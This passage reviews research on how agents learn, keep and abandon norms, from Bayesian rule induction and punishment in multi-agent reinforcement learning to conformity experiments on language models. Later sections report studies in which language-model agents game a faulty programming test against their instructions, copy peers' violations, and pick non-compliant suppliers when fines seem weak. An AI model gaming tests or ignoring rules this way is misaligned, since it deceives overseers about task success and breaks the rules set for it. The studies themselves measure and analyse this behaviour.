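Brennan and colleagues found a similar pattern in small neural networks trained to predict which action the environment would reward. One network kept training on examples from its whole history. After about 21 sandbox rewards in each situation, its violation rate for rules that humans had always upheld was 12%, close to the counting agent's 13%. Another network trained only on the newest example, and its violation rate was more than 97% after three or four sandbox rewards. In these networks, mixing old examples into later training accounted for much of the rule's survival.

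### Rare violations and exact constraints

A designer who believes that humans never want a rule broken can build that belief into the agent in two ways. One is to choose a large β, as if the agent had already seen humans reward the rule many times. This makes violations rare, but their probability is never zero. The other is to have the agent assign probability q to the rule being an exact constraint, meaning that humans never reward breaking it, and probability 1 − q to the ordinary uncertain case.

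The table compares these priors with a prohibition, under which the agent can't break the rule. The second column covers 139 occasions on which humans reward the agent for following the rule. The last two columns cover a sandbox that the agent enters after 100 such occasions.

| Prior | Expected violations among humans | Sandbox rewards before at least half the copies break the rule | Sandbox rewards before a violation is likely |
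|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 1 | 4.5 | 100 | 12 |
| α = 1, β = 10,000 | 0.014 | 10,099 | 119 |
| q = 99%, otherwise α = β = 1 | 0.010 | 100 | 12 |
| Prohibition | 0 | never | never |

The large β and the 99% belief in an exact constraint look almost the same while humans reward the rule. Over a long enough time, however, the expected number of violations grows without limit under any finite β, while under the 99% belief it stays below −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. In the sandbox, the large β holds up better. The environment would never reward breaking an exact constraint, so a single reward for breaking the rule disproves the belief and leaves the agent with only its ordinary uncertainty, whereas it takes thousands of sandbox rewards to outweigh the large β.

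Both priors make the deployment likely to end early if the designer is wrong. Suppose humans actually reward the task on 5% of occasions, an operator keeps 100 copies running, and the whole deployment ends if no copy completes the task when humans reward it. With α and β at 1, the deployment has a 92% chance of lasting 139 occasions. The chance is 4% with the 99% belief and about 0.1% with either the large β or the prohibition.

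The choice between learning and prohibition is less stark if copies that choose wrongly are not always eliminated. Suppose that when humans reward the task, a copy that keeps the rule produces half as many new copies as one that breaks it, and that when humans reward the rule, a copy that breaks it produces none. Never breaking the rule is then best if humans reward the task at most half the time. An agent that learned how often humans reward the task and applied this cutoff would never break the rule during 100 sandbox rewards that followed 100 human ones, whereas the counting agent would probably break it within the first 12.

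Under the Diplomacy penalty, an imitated policy rules out violations only if it gives them a probability of exactly zero. A network that chooses by softmax gives every action a probability above zero, so imitation alone makes violations rare but not impossible.

### A proposed experiment with language models

Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether rules last in language models as they do in their own model, but have not reported any results.

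The experiments would give an open-weight language model tasks that conflict with a rule, and vary the task's value and the rule's importance independently. Some models would first train on human judgements and then in a sandbox that rewards only completing the task, while others would train in the opposite order. Within each order, some models would learn to predict which action the environment rewarded, and others would learn from the rewards for their own actions, with or without examples from earlier training.

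The researchers would then measure how often each model broke the rule as the task became more valuable, including at values beyond those in training. They would also record how much sandbox training it took before the model first broke the rule and before its usual behaviour reversed. Varying the task's value and the length of sandbox training separately could show whether large rewards, repeated rewards or both lead models to break the rule.

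A further comparison would add a penalty for departing from the model that had learned the rule. Brennan and colleagues expect a stronger penalty to make the rule last longer, but note that it isn't equivalent to a stronger prior in their model. The penalty's effect depends on the size of the reward for a violation, while the prior's effect depends on how many new outcomes there are relative to old ones.

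## What changes when agents also see what others approve and punish?

An agent that sees everyone around it cooperate does not know why they do so. The group may enforce a rule, its members may cooperate out of habit, or cooperating may benefit them most. The behaviour looks the same in all three cases until somebody defects, when the others are likely to punish the defector only if the group enforces a rule.

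*Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* describes how female fruit flies that watch other females mate come to prefer males of the colour they saw chosen. The preference spreads until it becomes a local tradition. The flies have a descriptive norm, but their choices alone don't show that they expect anything of one another. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) therefore includes sanctions in its definition, counting a behaviour as normative if people conventionally encourage it or discourage the alternative.

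A rough calculation shows how much an observer can learn from a punishment. Suppose the observer thinks a pattern of behavior is equally likely to be a rule or a habit. Suppose also that others punish half of all deviations from a rule and react with hostility to 2% of deviations from a habit. One punished deviation then raises the observer's belief in a rule from 50% to 96%, and one unpunished deviation lowers it to 34%. But if people break the rule only 5% of the time, the observer sees a punishment in one action out of forty.

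Observers can also mistake hostility for the enforcement of a norm. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that people tend to be unfriendly towards unfamiliar behaviour because it makes them uncomfortable, even if they have no rule in mind. If they reacted with hostility to 10% of unusual actions, one punishment would raise the observer's belief that a norm exists to only 83%.

### Punishment as part of the reward

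Punishment can change what an agent does even if the agent has no representation of a rule. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) placed groups of eight agents, drawn from a population of 12, in a world with plenty of berries. Each agent trained its own neural network by deep reinforcement learning and received only the pixels around it as input. A berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous, and an agent that ate it earned only 1 point per berry starting 100 steps later.

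Agents could also fire a beam at one another, in which case the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In two of the three conditions, some berries were taboo. When an agent ate one, the others saw it change colour, though it could not see the change itself. Any agent that then shot it gained 15 points instead of losing 20.

| Condition | Taboo berries | Did agents learn to avoid the poison? |
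|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | No |
| Important rule | The poisonous one | Yes |
| Silly rule | The poisonous one and a harmless one | Yes, faster and more fully |

Without a taboo, agents ate so many other berries before the poison took effect that they never learned which one was poisonous. Punishment followed the mistake much sooner than the poison's effects did. Once agents had learned to use punishment, groups with either set of rules earned more in total than groups without rules, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment.

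The second taboo, on a harmless berry, helped because punishing takes practice. Shooting gains points on average only if the chance that the target is marked is above 20/35, or 57%, so an agent that fires at random loses points. It has to learn to recognise marked agents, get close to them and aim. The second taboo gave agents more marked targets to practise on, and the skill was the same whichever berry the target had eaten. Once punishment is reliable, breaking a taboo loses points on average. Eating a harmless taboo berry earns 4 points and being punished loses 35, so eating the berry is worthwhile only if the chance of punishment is below about 11%.

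The agents first stopped shooting unmarked agents, then shot marked ones more often, and only then ate fewer taboo berries. Among the 15 populations with the important rule alone, those that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). In populations that also had the silly rule, the correlation was weaker and not statistically reliable. Köster and colleagues also tested trained agents individually in a room containing only a berry or a marked agent. Those that had trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish and more likely to avoid the poison.

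The silly rule's effect on total earnings was temporary. With training divided into ten periods, groups with the silly rule earned reliably more than groups with only the important rule in the fourth and fifth. An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), also found that some populations with only the important rule went back to shooting unmarked agents, while populations with the silly rule did not. The group loses 55 points each time this happens.

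These results don't show that punishment can sustain norms that require agents to sacrifice their own interests. An agent that avoids poison benefits itself, and the berries were plentiful enough that agents did not compete for them. The environment also rewarded agents for punishing. Without that reward, every shot would lose the shooter 20 points, and each agent would do better by leaving enforcement to others. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, describe one traditional solution, a "metanorm" of punishing those who fail to punish, though someone must still take a loss to enforce it. They warn that norms can collapse when too few agents enforce them.

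Köster and colleagues decided in advance which berries were taboo. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025) shows how people can create a taboo themselves. The first participants in a chain learned only that an action, such as eating poisonous berries, was unwise, and they passed this on to the next generation. Increasingly, teachers simply told learners not to do it, and learners inferred that it was forbidden. By the fourth generation, participants reliably judged the action to be impermissible and punishable.

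### Learning what the group disapproves of

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues removed the built-in taboo, so a violation was whatever the group happened to punish. Whenever one agent was close enough to shoot another, all agents received a record of what the potential shooter saw and whether it fired. Each agent used these records to train a classifier, a neural network that predicted whether the group would disapprove of what another agent was doing.

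An agent received a bonus for shooting when its classifier estimated at least a 50% probability of disapproval, and a penalty, usually twice as large, for shooting when the estimate was lower. It received nothing for complying with a norm, but it had to learn to comply because a first hit froze it for 25 steps and a second one soon afterwards cost it 10 points.

The 50% cut-off works like strongly conformist copying of punishment. If the group punishes free-riding on 60% of occasions, an accurate classifier counts it as disapproved, and the bonus encourages every agent to punish it more. If the group punishes it on only 40% of occasions, the classifier doesn't count it as disapproved, and the penalty discourages even the existing punishment.

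Vinitsky and colleagues tested these agents in two games. In one, agents could replant berries in any of three colours, and each colour grew faster the more of it there was. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half got twice as much from green. Everyone gained if the group concentrated on one colour, but each agent preferred eating to planting. In the other game, apples grew only if agents concentrated on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. An agent's colour showed what work it had last done, and grey usually meant it was free-riding.

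The baseline group used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm without the classifier's bonus. In both games, agents with the classifier coordinated better and earned more total reward, after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. They punished others, by shooting them, about as often as the baseline group in the berry game and more often in the pollution game, so the improvement came from whom they punished. In the berry game, they more often punished agents for departing from the group's chosen colour.

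Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early on and punished those who didn't, the classifiers learned to classify planting blue as approved, and the bonus for punishing along with the group kept the norm in place. The agents learned from public sanctions what the group punished, which differed from what its members wanted.

Agents with the classifier still outperformed the baseline when they learned only from punishments they had seen themselves, but they did worse than with the full public record. The classifier also had to stop learning after 50 million steps, because otherwise total earnings rose early in training and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that once punishment had nearly eliminated a behaviour, the classifier no longer received examples of it and stopped classifying it as disapproved. Alternatively, stray shots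 at cooperators may have trained it to classify cooperation as disapproved. Freezing the classifier avoids both problems, but then agents can't learn a new norm if the group adopts one.

### Inferring a rule from what others give up

Agents can sometimes infer a rule without seeing any punishment, because people who follow it pass up things they would otherwise take. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that assume everyone else knows and follows the same rules while pursuing their own interests. The agents use planning to predict what someone would do with and without each possible rule, compare these predictions with what others do, and update their belief in the rule by Bayes' theorem.

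Suppose a newcomer starts out 5% confident that a rule forbids picking apples on another agent's land, and adopts the rule when its confidence reaches 95%. If agents leave those apples alone 95% of the time under the rule and 50% without it, each apple left alone multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 1.9, so the newcomer needs ten such observations. If agents would leave the apples alone only 10% of the time without the rule, three observations are enough. A rule that demands a sacrifice is therefore easier to infer than one that agents would mostly follow anyway.

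In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulations, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five rules about picking apples, cleaning a river and paying the cleaner. Within 300 steps, it had learned 83% of the rules on average, whereas agents that learn only from rewards and punishments may need millions of steps. But only 32% of the rules it accepted were among the five. Some of the extra rules overlapped with the real ones. Others reflected circumstances, such as a rule against moving when the river was more than 55% polluted, which nobody had broken because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty.

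The newcomer also made the opposite mistake. Farmers had to pay their cleaner in apples, but often failed because they had to chase the cleaner first. The newcomer often took these failures to mean that there was no obligation, so its average belief in the obligation reached only 40%.

These agents comply because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan give them an internal penalty for breaking rules they believe in. The expected penalty is the full penalty multiplied by the agent's degree of belief in the rule. If the full penalty is 1 and the agent is 80% sure of the rule, it should break the rule for any gain above 0.8. Even an agent that is certain a norm exists can defect if the gain is large enough. This differs from the copying rules described earlier, under which learning what others do and being drawn to do it are the same process.

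### What happens when compliance falls

In such a model, each violation is evidence against the rule, so newcomers learn more slowly as compliance falls. In the apple example with a 50% baseline, one violation cuts the odds of the rule to a tenth of their previous value, which cancels the effect of between three and four acts of compliance. The table shows how many observations a newcomer needs at different levels of compliance, based on the average effect of each observation.

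| Compliance in the group | Observations before a newcomer adopts the rule |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 |
| 95% | about 12 |
| 85% | about 30 |
| 80% | about 110 |
| 75% | never |

Below about 78% compliance, a newcomer becomes more confident over time that there is no rule, although others leave the apples alone far more often than they would without a rule. If the newcomer then starts picking apples, the next newcomer sees even less compliance. Norms in this model can therefore have a tipping point even though agents don't copy one another's actions. A group that replaces its members quickly can lose a norm at higher compliance, because newcomers have less time to learn it.

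Visible punishment makes the norm easier to pass on. At the punishment rates from the earlier calculation, a punished violation is 2.5 times as likely if there is a rule as if there isn't, so seeing one strengthens belief in the rule more than seeing an act of compliance does. If others punish half of the violations, newcomers can learn the rule as long as compliance is above about 62%.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simulated turnover without punishment. When one of the six agents died, a newcomer with little belief in any rule replaced it. The group passed on a prohibition against picking too many apples even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600. The obligations applied only to agents in certain roles, so a newcomer often had just one other agent to learn from. Every ten steps, agents also reconsidered which rules to follow, which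 could make them abandon an obligation halfway through. The next agent then had less to learn from, and eventually even agents who had once followed the obligations stopped believing in them.

Groups that began without rules also converged on shared ones, many of them pointless. The agents' shared beliefs coordinate their behaviour like a traffic light. Game theorists call the result a correlated equilibrium if no one gains by ignoring the signal. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) uses this concept to explain how norms emerge.

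### Professing a norm without following it

People can approve of cooperation and still defect. Zimmaro, Grilli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms*, model this by letting each agent choose both what to do and what to say is right. In their game, both players receive a benefit b if at least one of them cooperates, and the cooperators share a cost c. When c is between b and 2b, this is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is below b, it is a snowdrift game. An agent's utility is

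(1 − ψ)·payoff + ψ·[(1 − τ)·coherence + τ·conformity]

Here ψ is the weight on norms and τ is the share of that weight given to conformity. Coherence is 1 if the agent does what it says is right and 0 otherwise. Conformity depends on whether the agent's stated belief matches what others say (an injunctive norm), what they do (a descriptive norm), or a mixture of the two.

Conformity in this model affects what agents say, and only coherence links their words to their actions. A stronger desire to conform can therefore reduce cooperation. One example is a prisoner's dilemma with b = 0.5, c = 0.75 and ψ = 0.5, in which agents conform to what others say and everyone professes to believe in cooperation. According to Zimmaro and colleagues' formula, everyone cooperates if τ is 0.6, 40% of choices are cooperative if τ is 0.7, and nobody cooperates if τ is 0.75 or more. In all three cases, everyone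 still professes to believe in cooperation.

Zimmaro and colleagues then let agents adopt both the preferences and the behaviour of others with higher utility. When only τ could change and norms were injunctive, the prisoner's dilemma could end with every agent defecting while professing to believe in cooperation. When all the preferences could change, populations sometimes split. In a snowdrift game with b = 1.5 and c = 1, about 65% of agents gave norms nearly all the weight and almost always cooperated, while about a third gave norms almost no weight and almost always defected. Reporting only the average cooperation rate, about two-thirds, would hide this split.

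Zimmaro and colleagues measure cultural tightness as the chance that two people profess the same belief, multiplied by the chance that one acts in line with the other's professed belief. A tight culture need not be cooperative, since a population that believes in defection and always defects has the highest score. When the cost of cooperation rose relative to its benefit, tightness increased while cooperation fell and populations split more often. When cost and benefit rose together, both tightness and cooperation fell, because payoffs became large compared with the satisfaction of following norms. The abstract and the simulations link harder conditions to higher tightness, although one passage in the paper states the opposite.

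### When conformity hides what people want

If people conform, their behaviour is a poor guide to what they want. *A Computational Model of Self-Enforcing Norms* (Centola et al., 2005) cites a finding that white Americans in the late 1960s greatly overestimated other whites' support for segregation. It also cites Timur Kuran's account of the Soviet Union, where people hid their opposition to the regime partly because they feared their neighbours would denounce them. In cases like this, the threat of punishment makes support for a norm look stronger than it is. *Growing Unpopular Norms* (Merdes, 2017) models this kind of misperception as a possible cause of norms that persist against their followers' interests without outside coercion.

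*Social norms as an interactive process* (Chen, Bosse and Woensdregt, 2024) simulated 50 agents divided equally among five levels of preferred drinking. How much an agent drank depended partly on its own preference and partly on what it believed others preferred, which was weighted 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Agents inferred one another's preferences from how much they drank. In some populations, agents assumed that others drank as much as they preferred, while in other populations they allowed for the fact that people conform.

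Allowing for conformity made agents less accurate except when conformity was weakest, even though everyone did conform. An agent could not see what others believed the norm to be, so it assumed they shared its own view. It then interpreted their behaviour in a way that confirmed that view, and small early differences between agents grew.

A simplified case with only heavy and light drinkers shows how this happens. Suppose an agent believes that 70% of people prefer to drink heavily and that everyone gives conformity a weight of 0.8. When it sees someone drink lightly, it knows that it would expect this 24% of the time from someone who prefers heavy drinking and 44% of the time from someone who prefers light drinking. Because it believes most people prefer heavy drinking, it concludes that this person probably does too (56%) and becomes more convinced of the norm. Under these assumptions,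 seeing light drinking can no longer correct the agent once it believes that more than 62.5% of people prefer to drink heavily. This cannot happen when the weight on conformity is 0.5 or less.

Agents that took behaviour at face value also made more mistakes as conformity increased, but they still correctly believed that preferences were diverse. Chen and colleagues started every population with an even spread of preferences, so their results don't show how well either method would detect a real majority.

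### Newcomers that must learn an unfamiliar norm

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether general-purpose language models can learn a norm from both behaviour and public sanctions. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café or a clothing shop, where everyone else is subject to the same hidden rule. There are 50 rules, such as which door to leave by, what shape a queue should take and who may sit where. They are arbitrary, so that a model can't succeed by recalling familiar customs. When anyone breaks the rule, a red cross appears on that agent for one step. At least one of the others breaks the rule while the newcomer is learning, so there is always some evidence to observe.

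The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule. It then carries out tasks in new situations without further learning, and succeeds only if it finishes the task without breaking the rule. The shortest route always involves a violation. The best of the seven models tested, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 55.3% of cases.

The models sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned themselves, but learned little from seeing others comply or receive sanctions. A newcomer that learns mainly from its own sanctions has to break a rule before it can learn to follow it. Training the models to predict which actions were permissible, for themselves and for others, improved their performance somewhat but did little to help them learn from others. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents, by contrast, did best when they learned from everyone's punishments.

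## Do language-model agents follow what their peers do?

The language models that Li and colleagues tested changed their behaviour without updating action values the way a Q-learner does. In almost all experiments on language-model agents, the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay fixed. Such an agent responds only to its context, the text it receives as input when it chooses, which contains its instructions, its own recent steps and whatever the experimenter reports about its peers.

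A peer's behaviour can influence a language-model agent only while some record of it remains in the agent's context. Most of these agents earn no payoff of their own. Their incentive to defect comes from a goal in their instructions, such as passing a test or saving money, which they could reach more easily by breaking a rule.

### Following a majority

In the simplest experiments, a model reads a list of its peers' opinions and then chooses its own. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, builds on a rule that De Marzo, Castellano and García found to describe these choices. If m is the share of peers who hold one opinion minus the share who hold the other, the model adopts the first opinion with probability

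P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If three-quarters of its peers hold the first opinion, m is 0.5. The model then adopts that opinion 73% of the time when β is 1 and 88% of the time when β is 2.

Suppose that everyone in a large population follows this rule. In the next round, a share P(m) holds the first opinion and the rest hold the second, so the new difference between them is

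m′ = 2P(m) − 1 = tanh(βm)

For small m, tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm, so each round multiplies a small majority by about β, which makes it grow if β is above 1 and shrink if β is below 1. When β is 1 or less, even a large majority shrinks, because tanh(βm) is smaller than βm whenever m is positive. Consensus therefore requires a β above 1, and even then it may be partial. The population settles with about 93% on one side when β is 1.5, but just over two-thirds when β is 1.05.

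This is Brock and Durlauf's equation when neither option has a private advantage. For small majorities, a β of 1 also separates proportional from conformist copying. If 510 of 1,000 peers hold an opinion, a model with a β of 1 adopts it 51% of the time.

De Marzo and colleagues reported that β falls as groups get larger, so groups above a critical size fail to reach consensus. They put this size at about 50 for Llama-3-70B and at 1,000 or more for more capable models. Itkin points out that the equation for m′ doesn't contain group size, so size can affect m′ only by changing β. He proposes that the critical size is a limit of perception, because a narrow majority is harder to spot in a long list.

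Itkin put De Marzo and colleagues' question to six models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 identified the majority perfectly at every group size, and β for DeepSeek's model stayed at about 1.9. For the other three, β declined as the list grew. Itkin estimates that consensus fails at about 900 agents for GPT-4o and about 1,600 for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3.3-70B. These estimates are rough, partly because his method overestimates β in small groups.

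When Itkin added the number of peers on each side to GPT-4o's prompt, the decline disappeared, as his explanation predicts. He also reports that β stayed constant when he asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, not which it would choose. He counts this as support for his explanation, but it may be evidence against it. If GPT-4o was reading the same long lists, it could find the majority when asked, and the decline came from failing to do so when choosing its own opinion.

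### Conforming to unanimous peers

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. People agreed with the actors in about 32% of these trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. Each model saw seven peers agree on a wrong answer to a question about line lengths, science or logic.

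The models switched from their own answer to their peers' answer in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first. Without this reasoning, the small model Llama-3.2-3B conformed in 40.8% of trials, and no other model exceeded 16.9%.

Average conformity also rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even an arbitrary division into blue and green groups produced a difference. In Asch's experiments with people, a single actor who gave the right answer reduced conformity to about 5.5%. A correct peer from the same group as the majority did not change the models' conformity. When the majority came from the model's own group and the correct peer came from the other group, conformity increased to 21.4%.

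In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) used questions with several reasonable answers. They asked six models 100 times each to fill a blank in a sentence, to find out which words each model preferred. They then gave the model a choice between two words and told it that all the other participants had chosen the one it picked less often by itself.

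| Word that ten peers chose | Average rise in the model's use of it |
|---|---|
| Another of the model's preferred words | 49 percentage points |
| A word it had never used, close in meaning | 30 |
| A word it had never used, less close in meaning | 24 |
| A word it had never used, far in meaning | 0 |

When the peers chose another preferred word, Gemini 3.8 Flash's use of it rose the most, by 73 points, and Claude Opus 5.5's rose the least, by 33, though Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested each of these two models on only eight questions. A single peer produced an average rise of 22 points. Going from five peers to ten made little difference.

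The bottom row is hard to reconcile with the mixture rule, under which an agent would copy an odd word as readily as a plausible one. The models look more like agents that use value shaping or the prior rule. Under either, peers can change a close choice but have little effect when the agent strongly prefers one option.

Neither experiment involved a norm or a sacrifice. Following others is more reasonable when several answers are acceptable than when one is wrong, so the two studies' figures can't be used to rank the models they tested.

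### When a peer breaks a rule

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines a clearer case of breaking a norm. It reports 17 experiments with preregistered designs and predictions, involving 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it played. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions forbade them to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

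An agent that broke this rule could pass the faulty test. Researchers call this reward hacking, or getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When these agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule. Vaid then placed them in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record, which listed each teammate's previous submission and marked it as accepted if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted violation in the record, 94% broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

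This gap probably overstates the influence of peers. The violations in these teams came from the agents themselves, so they were probably more common on problems where the rule was easy to break. Agents that saw a violation would then have faced those problems more often than agents that saw none.

Vaid avoided this difficulty in a later experiment by planting the records himself.

| Model | No accepted violation | One | Three |
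|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still large. Luna's high starting rate probably comes from a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone broke the rule after reading that sentence. Only 4 of 68 agents broke it when they worked in teams with an empty record and were not shown the sentence.

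Claude Opus 5.5 did not follow its peers. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted violation. This makes it unlikely that the model obeyed the rule only because it could not find a way to break it. However, 84 cases without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 4%, and Vaid tested no other Anthropic model. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues that he cites, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' violations far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task or the version.

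### Labels and warnings

Vaid also varied both how the record described the same violation and what teammates wrote in a team chat. The figures below are for GPT-5.6 Luna and come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| An accepted violation | 96% |
| An accepted violation, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
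| A violation after review by another AI agent, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| A violation with no label | 64% |
| A violation with no label and a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |
| An accepted violation and the same warning | 82% |

A warning worked much better before the system had accepted a violation than afterwards. In teams with one violator and no labels, 61 of 80 agents broke the rule when there was no warning, 12 did so after one warning, and 2 after two. The warnings had to appear in the chat to work. When an honest agent left a note above its code in the record, about as many agents copied the violation as without the note.

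Rejecting violations was less effective at preventing further ones than one might expect. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 violations, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them broke the rule. These agents knew the rule, and nearly all knew that the violation they saw had been rejected, so they were not simply mistaken about what the reviewer approved of.

### Permission or method?

Vaid considers two explanations for why violations spread. The acceptance of a violation may act as permission, or the violation may show agents a method they would not have found on their own.

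Seeing the method can't explain why acceptance makes such a difference when the code stays the same, or why the sentence about acceptance had an effect, since that sentence showed agents no method. But permission can't explain why a third of the agents copied violations that a reviewer had almost always rejected. Showing lone agents a working violation with no author also raised the violation rate, from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

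When Vaid attributed that anonymous violation to a teammate whose submission the system had accepted, the rate stayed the same, which seems to count against permission as the explanation. But the code in the example may be why the rate did not change. In a later experiment, 48 of 84 agents copied a violation written by another agent, while 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. The experimenters probably wrote the anonymous example too, since Vaid had not yet collected violations from teams.

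He also looked for signs of permission inside a smaller open model, Llama-3.1-8B. He measured its internal activity on a scale from 0, when it worked alone, to 1, when its instructions allowed violations. The average was 0.49 after a violation labeled as accepted and 0.35 after the same violation without labels, so seeing the violation accounted for most of the rise. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the label made a difference.

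Agents may also learn from acceptance what succeeds. Honest work always failed the faulty test, so an agent that copied an accepted violation was also copying a more successful peer. When agents saw six honest teammates fail and no violations, 14% broke the rule, even though they had seen no method to copy and no peer get away with a violation. None broke it when the record was empty. Some of the spread may be what research on simulated agents calls payoff-based copying.

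### How far the influence reaches

Since the weights are fixed, a peer's influence should fade when the agent loses the text that carried it. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When the same conversation continued, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted violation broke the rule, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the influence depended on keeping the conversation.

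The influence can also pass from agent to agent. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled previous work from six neighbours. He planted one agent that broke the rule in every round and 64 that always worked honestly. On the first of two problems, the share of the other agents breaking the rule rose from 11% in the round after the first violation to 30% three rounds later. This share reached only 12% when the planted honest agents posted warnings.

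Agents with at least one violating neighbour broke the rule 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. An agent that copied the majority would have ignored one violator among six neighbours, so majority copying does not explain this behaviour. A few violations can therefore spread through a group that mostly follows the rule, without first reaching the tipping point they would have to pass if agents copied the majority.

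In the networks that worked on the second problem, however, no agent broke the rule in 3,055 submissions. Violations spread somewhat further in networks with random links than in clustered ones (34% versus 26%), but there were too few networks to establish a difference.

### What happened to the peer

Vaid's agents saw whether a violation succeeded. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) also told agents what happened to a peer after the peer chose. Twelve models acted as a purchasing assistant at a company subject to an environmental regulation. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner. Without the regulation, models chose a certified supplier in at most 8% of trials.

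In some conditions, the employee making the request added that the company's Austin office had bought from an uncertified supplier and been fined, had done the same and escaped an audit, or had used a certified supplier and passed an audit. The table shows compliance averaged over the results for each of the 12 models. For these results, the prompt mentioned the regulation without saying that it required anything.

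| News about the other office | No fine mentioned | Small fine | Medium fine | Large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| Fined | 92% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Escaped an audit | 52% | 30% | 68% | 82% |
| Complied | 91% | 71% | 92% | 98% |

The office broke the regulation in both the second and third rows, but compliance rose in one and fell in the other. An agent that copied its peer's action would have complied less in both cases. The models also responded to the outcome, and seeing a violator fined raised compliance about as much as seeing a peer comply.

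Responses varied widely between models. When the fine was small, learning that the other office had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%, but GLM 4.7 Flash still complied only about a quarter of the time or less. Each model faced each condition only 25 times. When models learned that the other office had escaped a fine, average compliance fell at every level of fine, but Okamoto and colleagues found a statistically reliable effect in just two models.

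The remarks also differed in more than the outcome. The one about a fine gave the amount as $4,800, twice the small fine that the regulation carried, and added that the legal department wanted people to keep it in mind. The one about escaping a fine mentioned a saving of about $2,400. Every condition that reported what the other office did also reported what followed, so the results can't show how much the peer's action mattered by itself.

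### Do small fines lower compliance?

In Okamoto and colleagues' detailed results, information about penalties had mixed effects on compliance, depending on how the prompt worded the regulation. They nevertheless write that this information reduced compliance in all the models.

| Wording | Compliance, no fine mentioned | Compliance, small fine |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation requires certified suppliers | 98% | 84% |
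| The regulation exists | 70% | 45% |
| The regulation exists but is optional | 15% | 34% |

With the strictest wording, five of the 12 models complied every time, with or without the fine. Most of the overall decline in compliance came from Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4, which fell from 100% to 48%. With the neutral wording, compliance fell in nine models, stayed about the same in two and rose in one. When the regulation was optional, a small fine usually raised compliance.

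Okamoto and colleagues interpret the declines as evidence that agents treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule, and no longer see the rule as a prohibition. Similarly, a well-known study found that more parents collected their children late after daycare centres introduced a fine. The rise under the optional wording also fits this account, since a small fine gives agents a reason to comply when they have no obligation to.

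However, the small fine came with a statement that an audit was unlikely. If an agent estimated the chance at 20%, the expected fine would be $480, far less than the $2,400 it could save. Models may have complied less because the statement implied weak enforcement, even if they did not treat the fine as a price. Varying the size of the fine and the chance of an audit separately would distinguish these explanations.

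### Sharing a resource

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues let agents make their own rules, whereas in the programming and purchasing experiments the rule came from outside the group. The agents fished from a common stock that regrew between rounds. They could see how well a few others had done, pay to punish someone, and propose and vote on a norm for the group.

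Gupta and colleagues first simulated simple agents that copied higher-earning peers using a version of the Fermi rule. These agents depleted the stock faster when the researchers switched off punishment after 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced the simple agents with language models, which read about their peers' results and decided for themselves whether to imitate them.

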